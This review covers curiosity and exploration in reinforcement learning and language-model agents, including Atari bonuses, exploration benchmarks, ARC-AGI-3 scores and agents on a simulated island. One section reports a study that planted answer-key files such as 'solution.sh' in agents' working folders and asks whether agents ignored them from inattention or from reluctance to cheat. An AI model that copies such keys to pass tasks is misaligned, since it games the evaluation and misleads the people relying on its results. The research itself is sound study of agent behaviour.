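When training covered 200 different mazes, the agent without curiosity reached the goal half the time, and none of the curiosity bonuses significantly improved on that. Yuan and colleagues explain that some of these mazes put the goal near the start. An agent can find its first rewards in the easy mazes and learn from them, so training on varied mazes partly reduces the need for exploration.

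Varied levels also change which bonus works best. When each episode used a different level of *Super Mario Bros.*, agents with episodic bonuses explored best, which fits the results from the lava rooms. Agents with a combination of two bonuses explored better than those with any single one. These agents had no extrinsic reward, so the result doesn't show how much a combination would help with a task.

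No mixture of bonuses is best in every game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Hybrid Intrinsic Reward Model* (2025) lists the best mixture for each of eight Procgen games, which have program-generated levels, and all eight mixtures differ in their bonuses or in how they combine them. Some may have come first by luck, since picking the best of many candidates favours those that happened to have good runs.

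### When curiosity helps, changes nothing or does harm

The Never Give Up experiments compare the same learning algorithm with and without an RND bonus. Each agent trained for 35 billion frames, and the table gives average scores over three runs.

| Game | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 2,300 | 10,400 |
| *Venture* | 2,000 | 2,700 |
| *Pong* | 20.9 | 20.7 |
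| *Breakout* | 838 | 816 |
| *Beam Rider* | 111,100 | 85,700 |
| *Private Eye* | 32,500 | 19,500 |

Curiosity helps most when rewards are rare and reaching new places brings the agent closer to them, as in *Montezuma's Revenge* and the nine-room maze. The agent also needs enough time to benefit. Yuan and colleagues tested seven bonuses on five Atari games with only 100 million frames, and agents with a bonus beat the agent without one in 11 of the 35 combinations. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, only RND helped, raising the score from 43 to 160. Five of the 11 successes came from *Seaquest*, which Ali Taïga and colleagues class as easy to explore. These results don't support Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that bonuses are generally helpful in hard games.

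A moderate bonus makes little difference in games with frequent rewards, such as *Pong* and *Breakout*. Changing the largest β in the 32-policy agent from 0.3 to 0.2 or 0.5 lowered its average score on hard games but had little effect on games with frequent rewards.

Curiosity does harm when it draws the agent away from its task, either because new states lie in the wrong direction or because noise, such as the television, distracts it. The harm can depend on the agent's design. In *Private Eye*, adding RND to a single policy lowered the score by 40 per cent, but the 32-policy agent, which used a different bonus, scored 100,000, compared with the human score of 69,600. In *Beam Rider*, the 32-policy agent did even worse than the single policy with RND.

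A game's reputation alone is not enough to predict whether a curiosity bonus will help. On *Gravitar*, bonuses lowered the score in the experiments by Ali Taïga and by Yuan, but RND raised it from 13,300 to 15,600 in the longer Never Give Up runs. A designer therefore also has to test the agent without a bonus. If that agent already finds rewards regularly, curiosity probably has little to add. If it never finds any, a bonus is worth trying, preferably with a separate policy that ignores the bonus.

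## How well do language-model agents explore?

The agents in the Atari experiments started with no knowledge of their games. An agent built on a language model already knows from its training text that keys open doors and that a program's settings are often in a file called "config". This knowledge can help the agent find something useful quickly, but can also make it act on its first guess without checking the alternatives. Several experiments from 2026 show that agents often fail to check.

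### Three searches with traps

In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) gave language models a fixed number of queries to find the best answer in a hidden environment. Each of the three tasks has mediocre answers that are easy to find and a much better one that takes exploration to find.

In *HillSearch*, the model picks a number between 0 and 10 and learns the height of a hidden curve at that point. The curve has seven hills up to 5 high and one very narrow peak 20 high. A model that keeps climbing the first hill it finds will miss the peak.

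In *TreeSearch*, the model starts at the root of a tree and can query any node next to one it already knows. Six branches lead from the root, and each soon splits into five paths. Three of the branches are traps. Their values start at 2, rise by 1 per step for six steps and then hardly rise, so a path of about 40 nodes ends at about 16 points. The three good branches start at 1 but rise by 4 per step, and reach 45 after 12 nodes. A trap is worth more than a good branch only at the first node. At the second, a trap is worth 3 and a good branch is worth 5, so a model could tell them apart with 12 queries, two in each branch. It would then need ten more to reach the end of a good path.

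In *MaxSatSearch*, the model sets 15 switches on or off and learns how many of 120 hidden conditions it has met. Eighty of these are copies of one condition, which requires four particular switches to be right. A random setting meets it one time in 16. Getting only three of the four right adds nothing to the count, so changing one switch at a time gives the model little guidance.

For each task, the researchers also wrote a program of a few lines that explores without a language model:

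- On HillSearch, it spreads 80 per cent of its queries over the whole range and uses the rest near the best point.
- On TreeSearch, it picks frontier nodes at random but favours those next to high values.
- On MaxSatSearch, it tries random settings for half the budget, then changes one switch at a time in the best setting so far. With 48 queries, the random half has a 79 per cent chance of getting the four important switches right at least once.

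The table gives average scores with 48 queries, where 1 is the best possible answer.

| Explorer | HillSearch | TreeSearch | MaxSatSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5-mini, minimal reasoning | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium reasoning | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.27 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Simple program | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

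No model beat the program on any task. The program had an advantage because the people who wrote it had also designed the traps, but its results did not depend on careful tuning. On HillSearch, it beat every model whether it spread out half of its queries or all of them.

GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its scores probably understate what it could do. However, more reasoning does not always help; GPT-5-mini did worse on HillSearch and TreeSearch when it reasoned more.

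JafariRaviz and colleagues examined the queries of Qwen2.5-7B, one of the smaller models, to see what went wrong. In one failed HillSearch run, it spread out its first six queries and placed the other 42 near hills it had already found. In TreeSearch, it usually followed each branch it entered all the way to the end. Raising the budget from 36 to 60 queries therefore increased its TreeSearch score only from 0.71 to 0.72, while GPT-5's score rose from 0.58 to 0.77.

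### Why several short runs can beat one long one

Long runs tended to get stuck, so the researchers tried dividing the budget among several separate runs and keeping the best answer. Each run attempted the whole task, unlike a lead agent's sub-agents.

In theory, splitting a fixed number of queries across several runs cannot beat the best possible single run. If four runs make 12 queries each, one run with 48 queries could make exactly the same queries and find the same answer. It could also do better, because it can use what it learns early to choose later queries.

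Splitting the budget nevertheless helped most models. On TreeSearch with 48 queries, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 with one run to 0.74 with two, 0.78 with three and 0.94 with four. The theory compares splitting with a perfect single run, and GPT-5's single runs were far from perfect, so this result doesn't contradict it.

A short calculation shows when splitting helps. Let q(x) be the probability that a run succeeds with a share x of the full budget. If p runs divide the full budget equally, the probability that at least one succeeds is

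1 − (1 − q(1/p))^p

Suppose q(x) = 0.2√x. A run with the full budget succeeds 20 per cent of the time, and a run with a quarter of it succeeds 10 per cent of the time. Continuing a run through the last three-quarters of the budget only doubles its chance of success, so the agent does better to use that portion for fresh starts. The chance that at least one of four short runs succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent.

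If q(x) = √x, the full run always succeeds and a quarter-budget run succeeds half the time, so at least one of four short runs succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94 per cent. Splitting does slightly worse here because the single run never fails. If the curve is scaled down but keeps its square-root shape, four short runs beat one full run as long as the full run succeeds less than about 91 per cent of the time.

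JafariRaviz and colleagues prove a similar result for every curve of the form q(x) = cx^α with α between 0 and 1, where each additional query adds less than the one before. But if a task needs a long, uninterrupted effort, the early queries add almost nothing to the chance of success, and splitting can make every run too short.

This happened on TreeSearch with 36 queries. When the researchers split them among four runs, each run had nine queries, too few to reach the end of a good path, so the best possible score was 33 points out of 45, or 0.73. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 0.75 with one run to 0.67 with four. With 48 queries, each of the four runs had 12, exactly the length of a good path, so GPT-5's jump to 0.94 comes from an unusually favourable case.

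### Summaries that list the gaps

The second remedy kept a single run but regularly replaced its history with a summary. The summary described the earlier work as a previous agent's and the model as the new agent taking over. On HillSearch, it listed all the points so far in order and the gaps between them. On TreeSearch, it listed the frontier nodes, and on MaxSatSearch, the switches the model had rarely tried in one of their two positions.

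JafariRaviz and colleagues tested summaries only with Qwen2.5-7B. They also compared both remedies on 50 random versions of each task, again with 48 queries:

| Method | HillSearch | TreeSearch | MaxSatSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run with its full history | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| One run with four summaries | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Four separate runs | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Simple program | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

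The two remedies helped about equally, though neither brought the model up to the level of the program.

The model could have worked out everything in the summaries from its own history, but they spared it the first step of deliberate exploration, which is finding the gaps. They also contained hints. The HillSearch summary included a question about whether the previous agent had got stuck, and the TreeSearch summary included an instruction not to continue blindly along the last path. The experiment therefore can't show how much the shorter history, the list of gaps and the hints each contributed to the gain.

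### Exploring without a task

A poor answer in these searches can result from weak exploration or from poor use of what the model found. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured exploration separately by giving agents no task, only up to 100 steps to learn as much as possible about a text-based environment. The three environments were a household, a set of science experiments and a crafting game with hidden recipes.

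For each environment, the researchers prepared a list of checkpoints, which are things a good explorer should discover, such as a room, an important object or what an object can do. They then calculated

coverage = checkpoints discovered / checkpoints on the list

To test whether the discoveries were useful, the researchers turned each agent's findings into written notes and gave them to Qwen3-4B, a small model that then attempted real tasks in the same environments. The last column of the table compares its success rate with and without the notes. All figures are averages over the three environments.

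| Explorer | Coverage | Change in Qwen3-4B's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on tasks | 12.6% | −1.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 points |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 30.9% | −1.7 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 points |

Language-model agents vary widely in how much they discover. Claude Opus 4.5, the newest model in the test, found nearly all the checkpoints, while the small open models missed more than two-thirds of them. Some agents stopped early, including Qwen2.5-7B, which took an average of about nine steps after it had been trained on tasks. Differences in coverage remained even when agents took the same number of steps. In the science environment, Llama 3.1-8B and Claude Opus 4.5 both used about 98 steps, but Llama covered 34 per cent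 of the checkpoints and Claude 89 per cent.

Training on tasks reduced coverage for both Qwen models. An agent rewarded only for finishing tasks gets no reward for exploring, so it learns a few reliable routines. Intrinsic rewards address the same problem in video games.

Notes from poor explorers slightly lowered the success rate. Changes of one or two points may be partly chance, but in a further test in the household environment, where two trained explorers had only ten steps each, both explorers' notes also made Qwen3-4B worse at its tasks. An agent that can use only a few steps for exploring may do better to start on the task directly.

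### Training agents to cover more ground

Ye and colleagues then used coverage as a reward. They trained agents with *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts from the same starting point. For each attempt, the program calculates

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose four exploration attempts cover 20, 30, 30 and 60 per cent of the checkpoints. The average is 35 per cent and the standard deviation is 15 points, so the advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. Training makes the actions in the last attempt more likely and those in the others less likely. The researchers mixed one exploration attempt with every five ordinary task attempts, which earned a reward for success.

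The table gives Qwen3-4B's average success rates over the three environments. Here the same agent explored, wrote the notes and attempted the task.

| Training | Task straight away | Exploring first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Tasks only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Exploration only | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Tasks and exploration | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Exploring first helped only the agents that had learned to explore. The agent with both kinds of training beat the task-only agent even when it went straight to the task, and more than half of its total advantage came from training, with the rest from exploring beforehand. These success rates don't account for the extra steps, which might not be worth a two-point gain if each step is slow or expensive.

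The training may have helped by making the agent less repetitive and better at recovering from errors. In failed attempts, the task-only agent had a repetition rate of 63 per cent and never recovered from an error, while the agent with mixed training had a repetition rate of 25 per cent and a recovery rate of 20 per cent.

The method needs a list of checkpoints for every training environment, so people must already know what there is to find. Coverage is therefore an extrinsic reward for exploring, unlike the novelty or learning progress that an agent can calculate itself. The test environments were also of the same kinds as the training environments. When the researchers moved objects, added distractions and changed some rules in the household environment, the agent with mixed training lost less of its performance than the task-only agent. This result is encouraging, but an altered household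 is much closer to the training environments than an unfamiliar billing program would be.

### Solutions that agents see and ignore

An agent can also find something important and not use it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in three sets of tasks. For *Terminal-Bench* (command-line tasks) and *SWE-Bench Verified* (real software faults to repair), they put a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. For *AppWorld* (everyday tasks such as managing emails), they added a command described as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

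The researchers tested two open models, gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7, and versions of a third, Command A Reasoning, that they had trained further. Each agent attempted every task ten times. An agent counted as having seen the solution if the file or command appeared in its output, and as having used it if any of its own commands referred to it, even just to open the file.

| Tasks | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it used the solution |
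|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6.3% |

The planted solutions raised gpt-oss-120b's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 44.5 to 55.9 per cent, but raised it by only one point on SWE-Bench Verified. The Terminal-Bench agents performed this poorly even though they had instructions to investigate every file they discovered. Those instructions increased the share of runs in which gpt-oss-120b used the solution from 23 to 37 per cent. They also raised its success rate on the original tasks, which contained no planted solution, from 40.0 to 44.5 per cent.

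More reasoning made a larger difference. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 11 per cent of runs at its lowest reasoning setting and 37 per cent at its highest. On SWE-Bench Verified, an additional file-editing tool made agents better at the tasks but less likely to use a solution they had seen, perhaps because they started editing before they had looked around.

On the original AppWorld tasks, an agent trained specifically for AppWorld succeeded on 44 per cent of single attempts, compared with 35 per cent for one trained on a broader range of command-line jobs. But with ten attempts per task, the broadly trained agent solved slightly more tasks, 64 per cent against 62. The narrow training had apparently made the agent more reliable but left it with fewer approaches to try. Engländer and colleagues also tried three ways of training agents to notice unexpected information,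 and none worked.

### Lack of curiosity or reluctance to cheat?

Engländer and colleagues attribute the ignored solutions to a lack of "environmental curiosity", the ability to recognise and investigate something unexpected but relevant. But a file called "solution.sh" looks like an answer key, so a well-behaved agent might leave it alone.

To find out, the researchers had GLM-4.7 read the agent's written reasoning over the next three turns each time an agent saw a solution but did not use it. The table shows how GLM-4.7 classified nearly all of these runs.

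| Agent and tasks | Never mentioned the solution | Mentioned it but made no plan to look at it | Preferred its own approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Terminal-Bench | 50.0% | 44.6% | 4.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, AppWorld | 78.3% | 21.0% | 0.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b, SWE-Bench Verified | 96.8% | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| GLM-4.7, Terminal-Bench | 75.7% | 19.5% | 1.8% |
| GLM-4.7, AppWorld | 99.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
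| GLM-4.7, SWE-Bench Verified | 98.5% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

No agent rejected the solution because it suspected a trap. However, GLM-4.7 could not classify an agent as refusing to cheat, because the researchers had not included that category. Such refusals would probably have been counted in one of the last two columns. On SWE-Bench Verified, those columns add up to about 3 per cent or less, so reluctance explains very little unless agents had reasons they did not write down. For gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench, they add up to almost half, so reluctance cannot be ruled out as a major explanation.

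Other tests suggest inattention. In one, the researchers waited until gpt-oss-120b first saw the file, then asked it to consider whether anything it had seen might be relevant. The message did not give it permission to use a ready-made answer, but its use of the solution rose from 37 to 53 per cent. In another, they put the solution in "README.md", a common name for instruction files that gives no reason to suspect cheating. The agent used this file about as rarely as it used "solution.sh".

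When the instructions told the agent to find and run the solution file, it did so in 95 per cent of runs. This shows that the agent could use the file, but the instruction both drew attention to the solution and gave permission to use it, so the result doesn't show which of these made the difference.

A cleaner test would plant something agents are clearly allowed to use, such as a colleague's note about the cause of a fault. If agents ignored the note as often as they ignore solutions, reluctance to cheat could not be the reason. This test would also measure useful curiosity more fairly, since most designers want an agent to read such a note but not to copy an answer key.

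### Games without instructions

All the models in these experiments have since had successors. The best evidence on recent models comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 turn-based puzzle games that ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The games come without instructions or a stated goal, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains. The agent has to try actions, work out the rules and the goal, and then win.

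For each level, the score compares the agent with the second-best of ten people playing for the first time:

score = (human's actions / agent's actions)²

The maximum score is 1, so an agent gains nothing by using fewer actions than the person. An agent that takes ten times as many actions scores only 0.01, which makes trying everything a poor strategy. Reasoning between actions does not lower the score.

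The best score when ARC-AGI-3 launched was 0.37 per cent, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to The Decoder. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 per cent and Claude Opus 5 30.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, at a cost of about $26,000. The score depends on how many actions an agent takes as well as which levels it completes, so 62.7 per cent is not the share of games Astra solved. An agent that completed every level with 26 per cent more actions than the human player would score about the same.

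These results show that at least some language models can explore an unfamiliar environment. But the benchmark measures exploration together with reasoning and planning, so an agent can improve its score by making better use of each observation, without choosing more informative actions.

The score also depends on the *harness*, the software that connects the model to the game and determines what the model can remember. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which lets a model keep notes from one step to the next, and 99.9 per cent with another harness adapted to OpenAI's models. The news site EconoTimes was still reporting both figures in late October 2026.

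Memory also made a big difference to GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The model scored 7.8 per cent in a harness that discarded its reasoning after every action. When OpenAI reran the games with the reasoning kept and old material summarised instead of cut off, the model scored 38.3 per cent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The true gain may be smaller, because these figures differ almost fivefold while OpenAI claims a threefold improvement in the title of *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). An agent that forgets what an action did may have to try it again, and every repeated action lowers the score in this benchmark.

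Some of the progress may also reflect practice with this type of puzzle. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games, although there is no evidence that it used the test games themselves. The Decoder compares the result with Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning, on which Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Opus 5 output the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making its first move, but it scored lower than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

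## Can language-model agents be made curious?

In experiments by Ye and colleagues, agents explored more when training rewarded coverage, but someone first had to list everything there was to find. Several other methods work without such a list. Some change how the language model is trained, and others change only what it records as it explores. Researchers disagree about what "curious" means, so whether any of these methods makes an agent curious depends partly on the definition.

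### A bonus for unusual answers

A language model can learn mathematics by trial and error if a program checks its final answers and rewards the correct ones. This training often makes the model settle too early on the reasoning that has worked so far and stop trying alternatives. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this with a curiosity bonus.

They first tried counting, with short codes like those in *#Exploration*. Most answers fell into the same or neighbouring codes, so the counts could not separate one line of reasoning from another. They then measured how unlikely each answer was according to the model that wrote it:

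surprise = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T)/T

T is the number of tokens in the answer, and each p is the probability the model gave to a token before choosing it. The model's reward is

total reward = r + ω × min(α × surprise, |r|/κ)

where r is the reward for the answer, ω and α set the size of the bonus, and κ caps it. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, with ω and α at 1 and κ at 2:

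| | Likely answer (surprise 0.1) | Unlikely answer (surprise 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Wrong | −0.9 | −0.6 |

Unusual correct answers earn the most and confident mistakes cost the most. The cap keeps a wrong answer from ever earning a positive reward.

With this bonus, a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, raised its average score on four mathematics tests from 48.2 to 50.6 per cent. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition, the share it solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 41.9 to 48.5 per cent. Its average score per attempt rose by only 2.5 points, which is less than one problem.

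The bonus helped only if it decreased over time. A permanent bonus left the average at 48.2, a gradual reduction raised it to 48.7 or 49.7, and strong early exploration followed by an abrupt end gave the 50.6. Dai and colleagues compared these schedules on the same four tests, so the best figure may be slightly too high.

A second version of the bonus rewards disagreement among several estimates of how well an unfinished answer will turn out. The average rose from 46.5 to 48.6 per cent with 16 estimates but hardly changed with two.

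The first bonus also kept the model more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones throughout training. Without the bonus, this difference gradually disappeared.

### Small networks that explore first

A language model explores slowly because it has to generate text for every move. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience*, give most of the trial and error to scouts, which are neural networks with only about 10,000 parameters. Their method has three stages:

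1. A scout learns a task by trial and error on an ordinary processor. It learns from the task's own reward, without a curiosity bonus.
2. A program converts the trained scout's games into text, and the language model learns to reproduce the moves.
3. The language model practises the task itself with reinforcement learning.

The tests used six kinds of task, including Sudoku, a small Rubik's cube and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

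| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, reinforcement learning alone | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, after stage 2 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, after stage 3 | 0.86 |
| Better of the two types of scout | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.60 |

The comparison with Gemini is uneven, because Gemini had no training on these tasks. On average, the language model finished only slightly ahead of the scout. Its lead was larger in Sudoku, where it scored 0.29 after copying the scout's moves and 0.97 after practising, compared with 0.85 for the best scout.

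On the hardest version of the cube, the method scored 0.90 after 9.6 hours of GPU time, while reinforcement learning alone scored 0.14 after 24 hours. Both models trained for the same number of steps. Wang and colleagues explain that each step was faster for the model with a scout because it wrote much shorter outputs.

Even a weak scout helped. A scout trained for only a tenth of the usual time solved the cube in 34 per cent of attempts, and the language model that learned from it solved the cube in 60 per cent.

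A scout of this kind needs a fast simulator, a compact description of each state and a short list of possible moves. A Rubik's cube provides all three, but a billing program does not, because an agent can type any command and the program's state includes thousands of lines of code.

### Rewarding a useful failure

Ordinary reinforcement learning treats each attempt separately, so an agent earns nothing for a failure that reveals how to succeed next time. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, train an agent on groups of up to three attempts at the same task. After each failure, the agent writes a reflection, which it can read during the next attempt. The return for an attempt includes later ones:

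return = reward in this attempt + γ × reward in the next + γ² × reward in the one after

If γ is 0.6 and a success is worth 1, a failed first attempt receives a reward of 0.6 when the second succeeds and 0.36 when only the third does. The approach is a form of *meta-reinforcement learning*, in which training on many tasks teaches an agent how to learn a new one.

The table compares it with the strongest ordinary method tested. Both methods trained the model Qwen3-4B. In Webshop, the agent has to buy a suitable product from a simulated online shop.

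| Task | Ordinary training: first attempt | Ordinary training: within three | Meta-training: first attempt | Meta-training: within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 44.1% | 42.4% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | 52.0% | 55.1% | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Webshop | 73.4% | 75.2% | 67.8% | 89.1% |

In Minesweeper and Webshop, meta-trained agents did worse on the first attempt but much better by the third. The method therefore suits agents that can retry a task, but not those with only one chance, such as an agent issuing a real refund.

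In Minesweeper, agents that kept only their reflections scored 80.5 per cent, compared with 74.4 per cent for those that also kept the full record of each attempt. Meta-training also helped with kinds of household task that were not part of the training, raising success on tasks that involved cooling an object from 58.1 to 81.0 per cent. Training took about twice as long, because the attempts in a group have to run one after another.

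### Theories that the agent revises

*WorldLLM* (2025), by Levy, Colas and colleagues, leaves the model's weights unchanged, whereas the three methods so far all change them before the model starts work. According to Amayuelas and colleagues, the system keeps plain-language hypotheses about how its environment responds, and a language model revises them to fit what the agent observes. The system has no extrinsic reward and chooses its actions using intrinsic signals from the hypotheses.

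For example, suppose one hypothesis is that seeds grow when the agent waters them. The agent waters a seed on bare rock and nothing happens. The prediction error gives it a reason to try more seeds in more places, until it reaches the better hypothesis that seeds need both water and soil.

Prediction error worked best of the signals, while learning progress did worse because it was hard to estimate. That ranking might not hold in a noisier environment because of the noisy-TV problem. People also have to define the kinds of hypothesis the system can consider.

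### Thirteen agents on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) studied what an agent does without a task or reward. They connected a coding assistant, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, to a body on a simulated island and left it for 30 hours. They ran this 13 times with identical starting conditions.

The island had twelve blocks, a rock, a ring and raised platforms, the highest of which was called the Spire. The agents received the positions of all objects as text and could move, stop, jump, and pick up, place or throw things. The researchers had also hidden a rule for the agents to discover, which was that throwing the rock hard enough created new blocks.

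The first message to each agent was "Begin". Whenever an agent stopped, a program told it to continue doing whatever it wanted. A separate file described the agent as curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. The model's weights never changed, and every hour the program restored the island and started a new conversation, so the agent kept only its own files, one for events and another for knowledge and techniques.

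The agents built towers, climbed, drew pictures with blocks, and invented versions of basketball and bowling. They also developed in different directions. Eight reached the Spire, the earliest in its second hour and the last in its thirtieth. Agent 12 never climbed onto a platform and instead drew a different figure in each of 25 consecutive hours.

Some activities resembled experiments. Agent 9 noticed that a block flew much higher when thrown during a jump. It suspected that the agent's motion carried over to the block, so a throw made while falling would go less high than usual. It tested this and was right. At least six agents discovered the jumping throw, which the researchers had not known was possible. An AI coding tool had added the rule when it wrote the island's program.

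Cloos and colleagues call this behaviour play because the agents made up rules, repeated activities with variations, used objects for make-believe and pursued goals for their own sake. The researchers make no claim about whether the agents enjoyed it.

### Did the agents learn anything useful?

The researchers then gave each agent four goals, with an hour for each, and compared the results with those of 13 new agents that had the same model and instructions but no notes.

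| Goal | After 30 hours on the island | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Build many towers of five blocks | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | No clear difference | No clear difference |

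Twelve blocks make only two towers of five, so anyone who built a third must have used the rock to make more blocks. Experience probably mattered less for the tallest tower because a newcomer could learn to stack blocks within the hour.

The comparison shows that time on the island was useful, but not that free exploration was the best use of it. Agents that had practised set tasks for 30 hours might have done better still, but Cloos and colleagues did not test this. The newcomers also had far less time in total, and at least one of them found the trick with the rock during its single hour.

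To find out whether the skills were in the notes, the researchers chose three agents and deleted every mention of one belief from each agent's files. They ran the edited and original versions five times on each goal.

| Agent | Deleted belief | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Throwing the rock makes blocks | It built two towers instead of six. Its other scores did not change. |
| 1 | Throws go higher during a jump | It took 19 minutes to land a block on the Spire instead of one, but put more objects there. |
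| 7 | Placing blocks is unreliable, so towers need throwing (false) | It built taller towers. |

The notes therefore contained usable skills, at least in these three cases. Agent 1's result also shows that a true belief can hinder an agent. Without its throwing technique, the agent probably went back to carrying objects up and placing them by hand, which is slower but more reliable.

### False beliefs that lasted

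Like Agent 7, Agent 12 had a false belief in its notes. It wrote that a jump lifted it by about two centimetres, marked this as "verified", and advised itself not to waste time on climbing. The other agents climbed by combining a jump with a move. Agent 12 never found this out because, after one bad test, its own advice kept it from trying again, which in effect removed the platforms from its frontier.

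The memory file came with instructions to separate verified facts from guesses and to correct any belief that turned out to be wrong. These instructions were not enough, because nothing made the agents retest what they had marked as verified.

Agent 10 did correct a mistake. It recorded that it had juggled two blocks for ten rounds without dropping one, and built a monument to celebrate. It then tried 50 rounds and completed them in 2.4 seconds, although a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to come down. The agent realised that it had been grabbing the blocks again just after letting go, so it cancelled the record and started over with stricter rules. It found the error only because it tried to extend a success. Agent 12's belief was about a failure, so that agent had no reason to return to it.

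### Did the prompt make them explore?

The file that called the agents curious might explain their behaviour, so Cloos and colleagues ran five more Opus 4.7 agents without the file and with shorter instructions. The range of activities did not clearly differ, although a comparison with only five agents could miss a small difference.

The description was therefore not necessary for varied behaviour. But these agents still had some encouragement to explore, because they received messages telling them to do whatever they wanted and their memory file included a suggestion to record hypotheses and mistakes.

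The description was not enough either. Five agents running GPT-5.5 and five running Kimi K2.6 received it and did far less. Only one GPT-5.5 agent recorded building a tower, no Kimi agent recorded drawing a pattern, and only one of the ten recorded reaching the Spire. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more time resting or working on their files. Each model ran in its own company's coding assistant, so the difference may come from the model, the assistant or both.

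### Five requirements for curiosity

Amayuelas and colleagues argue that current language-model agents are not curious, however varied their behaviour. Once training ends, a language model is a fixed function that converts the text so far into probabilities for the next token. More randomness, repeated attempts and tree search change which outputs are produced, and retrieved documents change the input, but the function stays the same. Amayuelas and colleagues call this exploring by sampling.

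A sampling agent and a curious agent would study a new material differently. The sampling agent generates many hypotheses and tests them in any order. The curious agent predicts what each possible experiment would show under each hypothesis, runs the one it expects to learn the most from, and uses the result to choose the next.

The paper derives five requirements from this and proposes behavioural tests for the first four, so researchers can judge a system without looking inside it.

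| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions. | It states the outcome before acting, and the tester compares this with what happens. |
| 2. Its predictions improve during the task because of what it observes. | Its errors on new cases fall more than those of an agent without the observations. |
| 3. It chooses actions by how much it expects to learn. | It prefers the more informative of two equally useful actions, and the preference disappears when the tester removes the learning signal. |
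| 4. It keeps the improvement after the observations have left its context. | Its accuracy survives a new conversation, but not if the tester also erases its memory. |
| 5. It chooses for itself what to predict. | None proposed |

An agent that meets the first four is curious about a subject someone else has chosen. The fifth applies to open-ended exploration.

By this standard, the bonus in *CDE* fails the first requirement because it measures how unusual the model's own text is rather than what the model knows about an environment. *Voyager* stores working code, but nothing in it predicts outcomes or chooses actions to improve predictions. Amayuelas and colleagues count *WorldLLM* as meeting the first four requirements. They consider AutoDiscovery the closest to meeting the fifth, although people still supply its datasets.

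Read strictly, the definition excludes several methods that researchers have long called curiosity. Pseudo-counts involve no prediction of what an action will do, and random network distillation predicts the output of an arbitrary network. The definition's requirements stay close to the theory of Schmidhuber, one of the paper's authors. Researchers who prefer a broader meaning can still use them, because listing which requirements a system meets is more informative than calling it "curious".

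### Do learning in context and tool use already count?

Amayuelas and colleagues discuss three objections. One is that a language model does learn during a task, because its predictions improve as results accumulate in its context, even though its weights stay the same. They accept that this can satisfy the first two requirements. But the model does not choose its actions to improve its predictions, and the improvement is lost when the observations drop out of the context.

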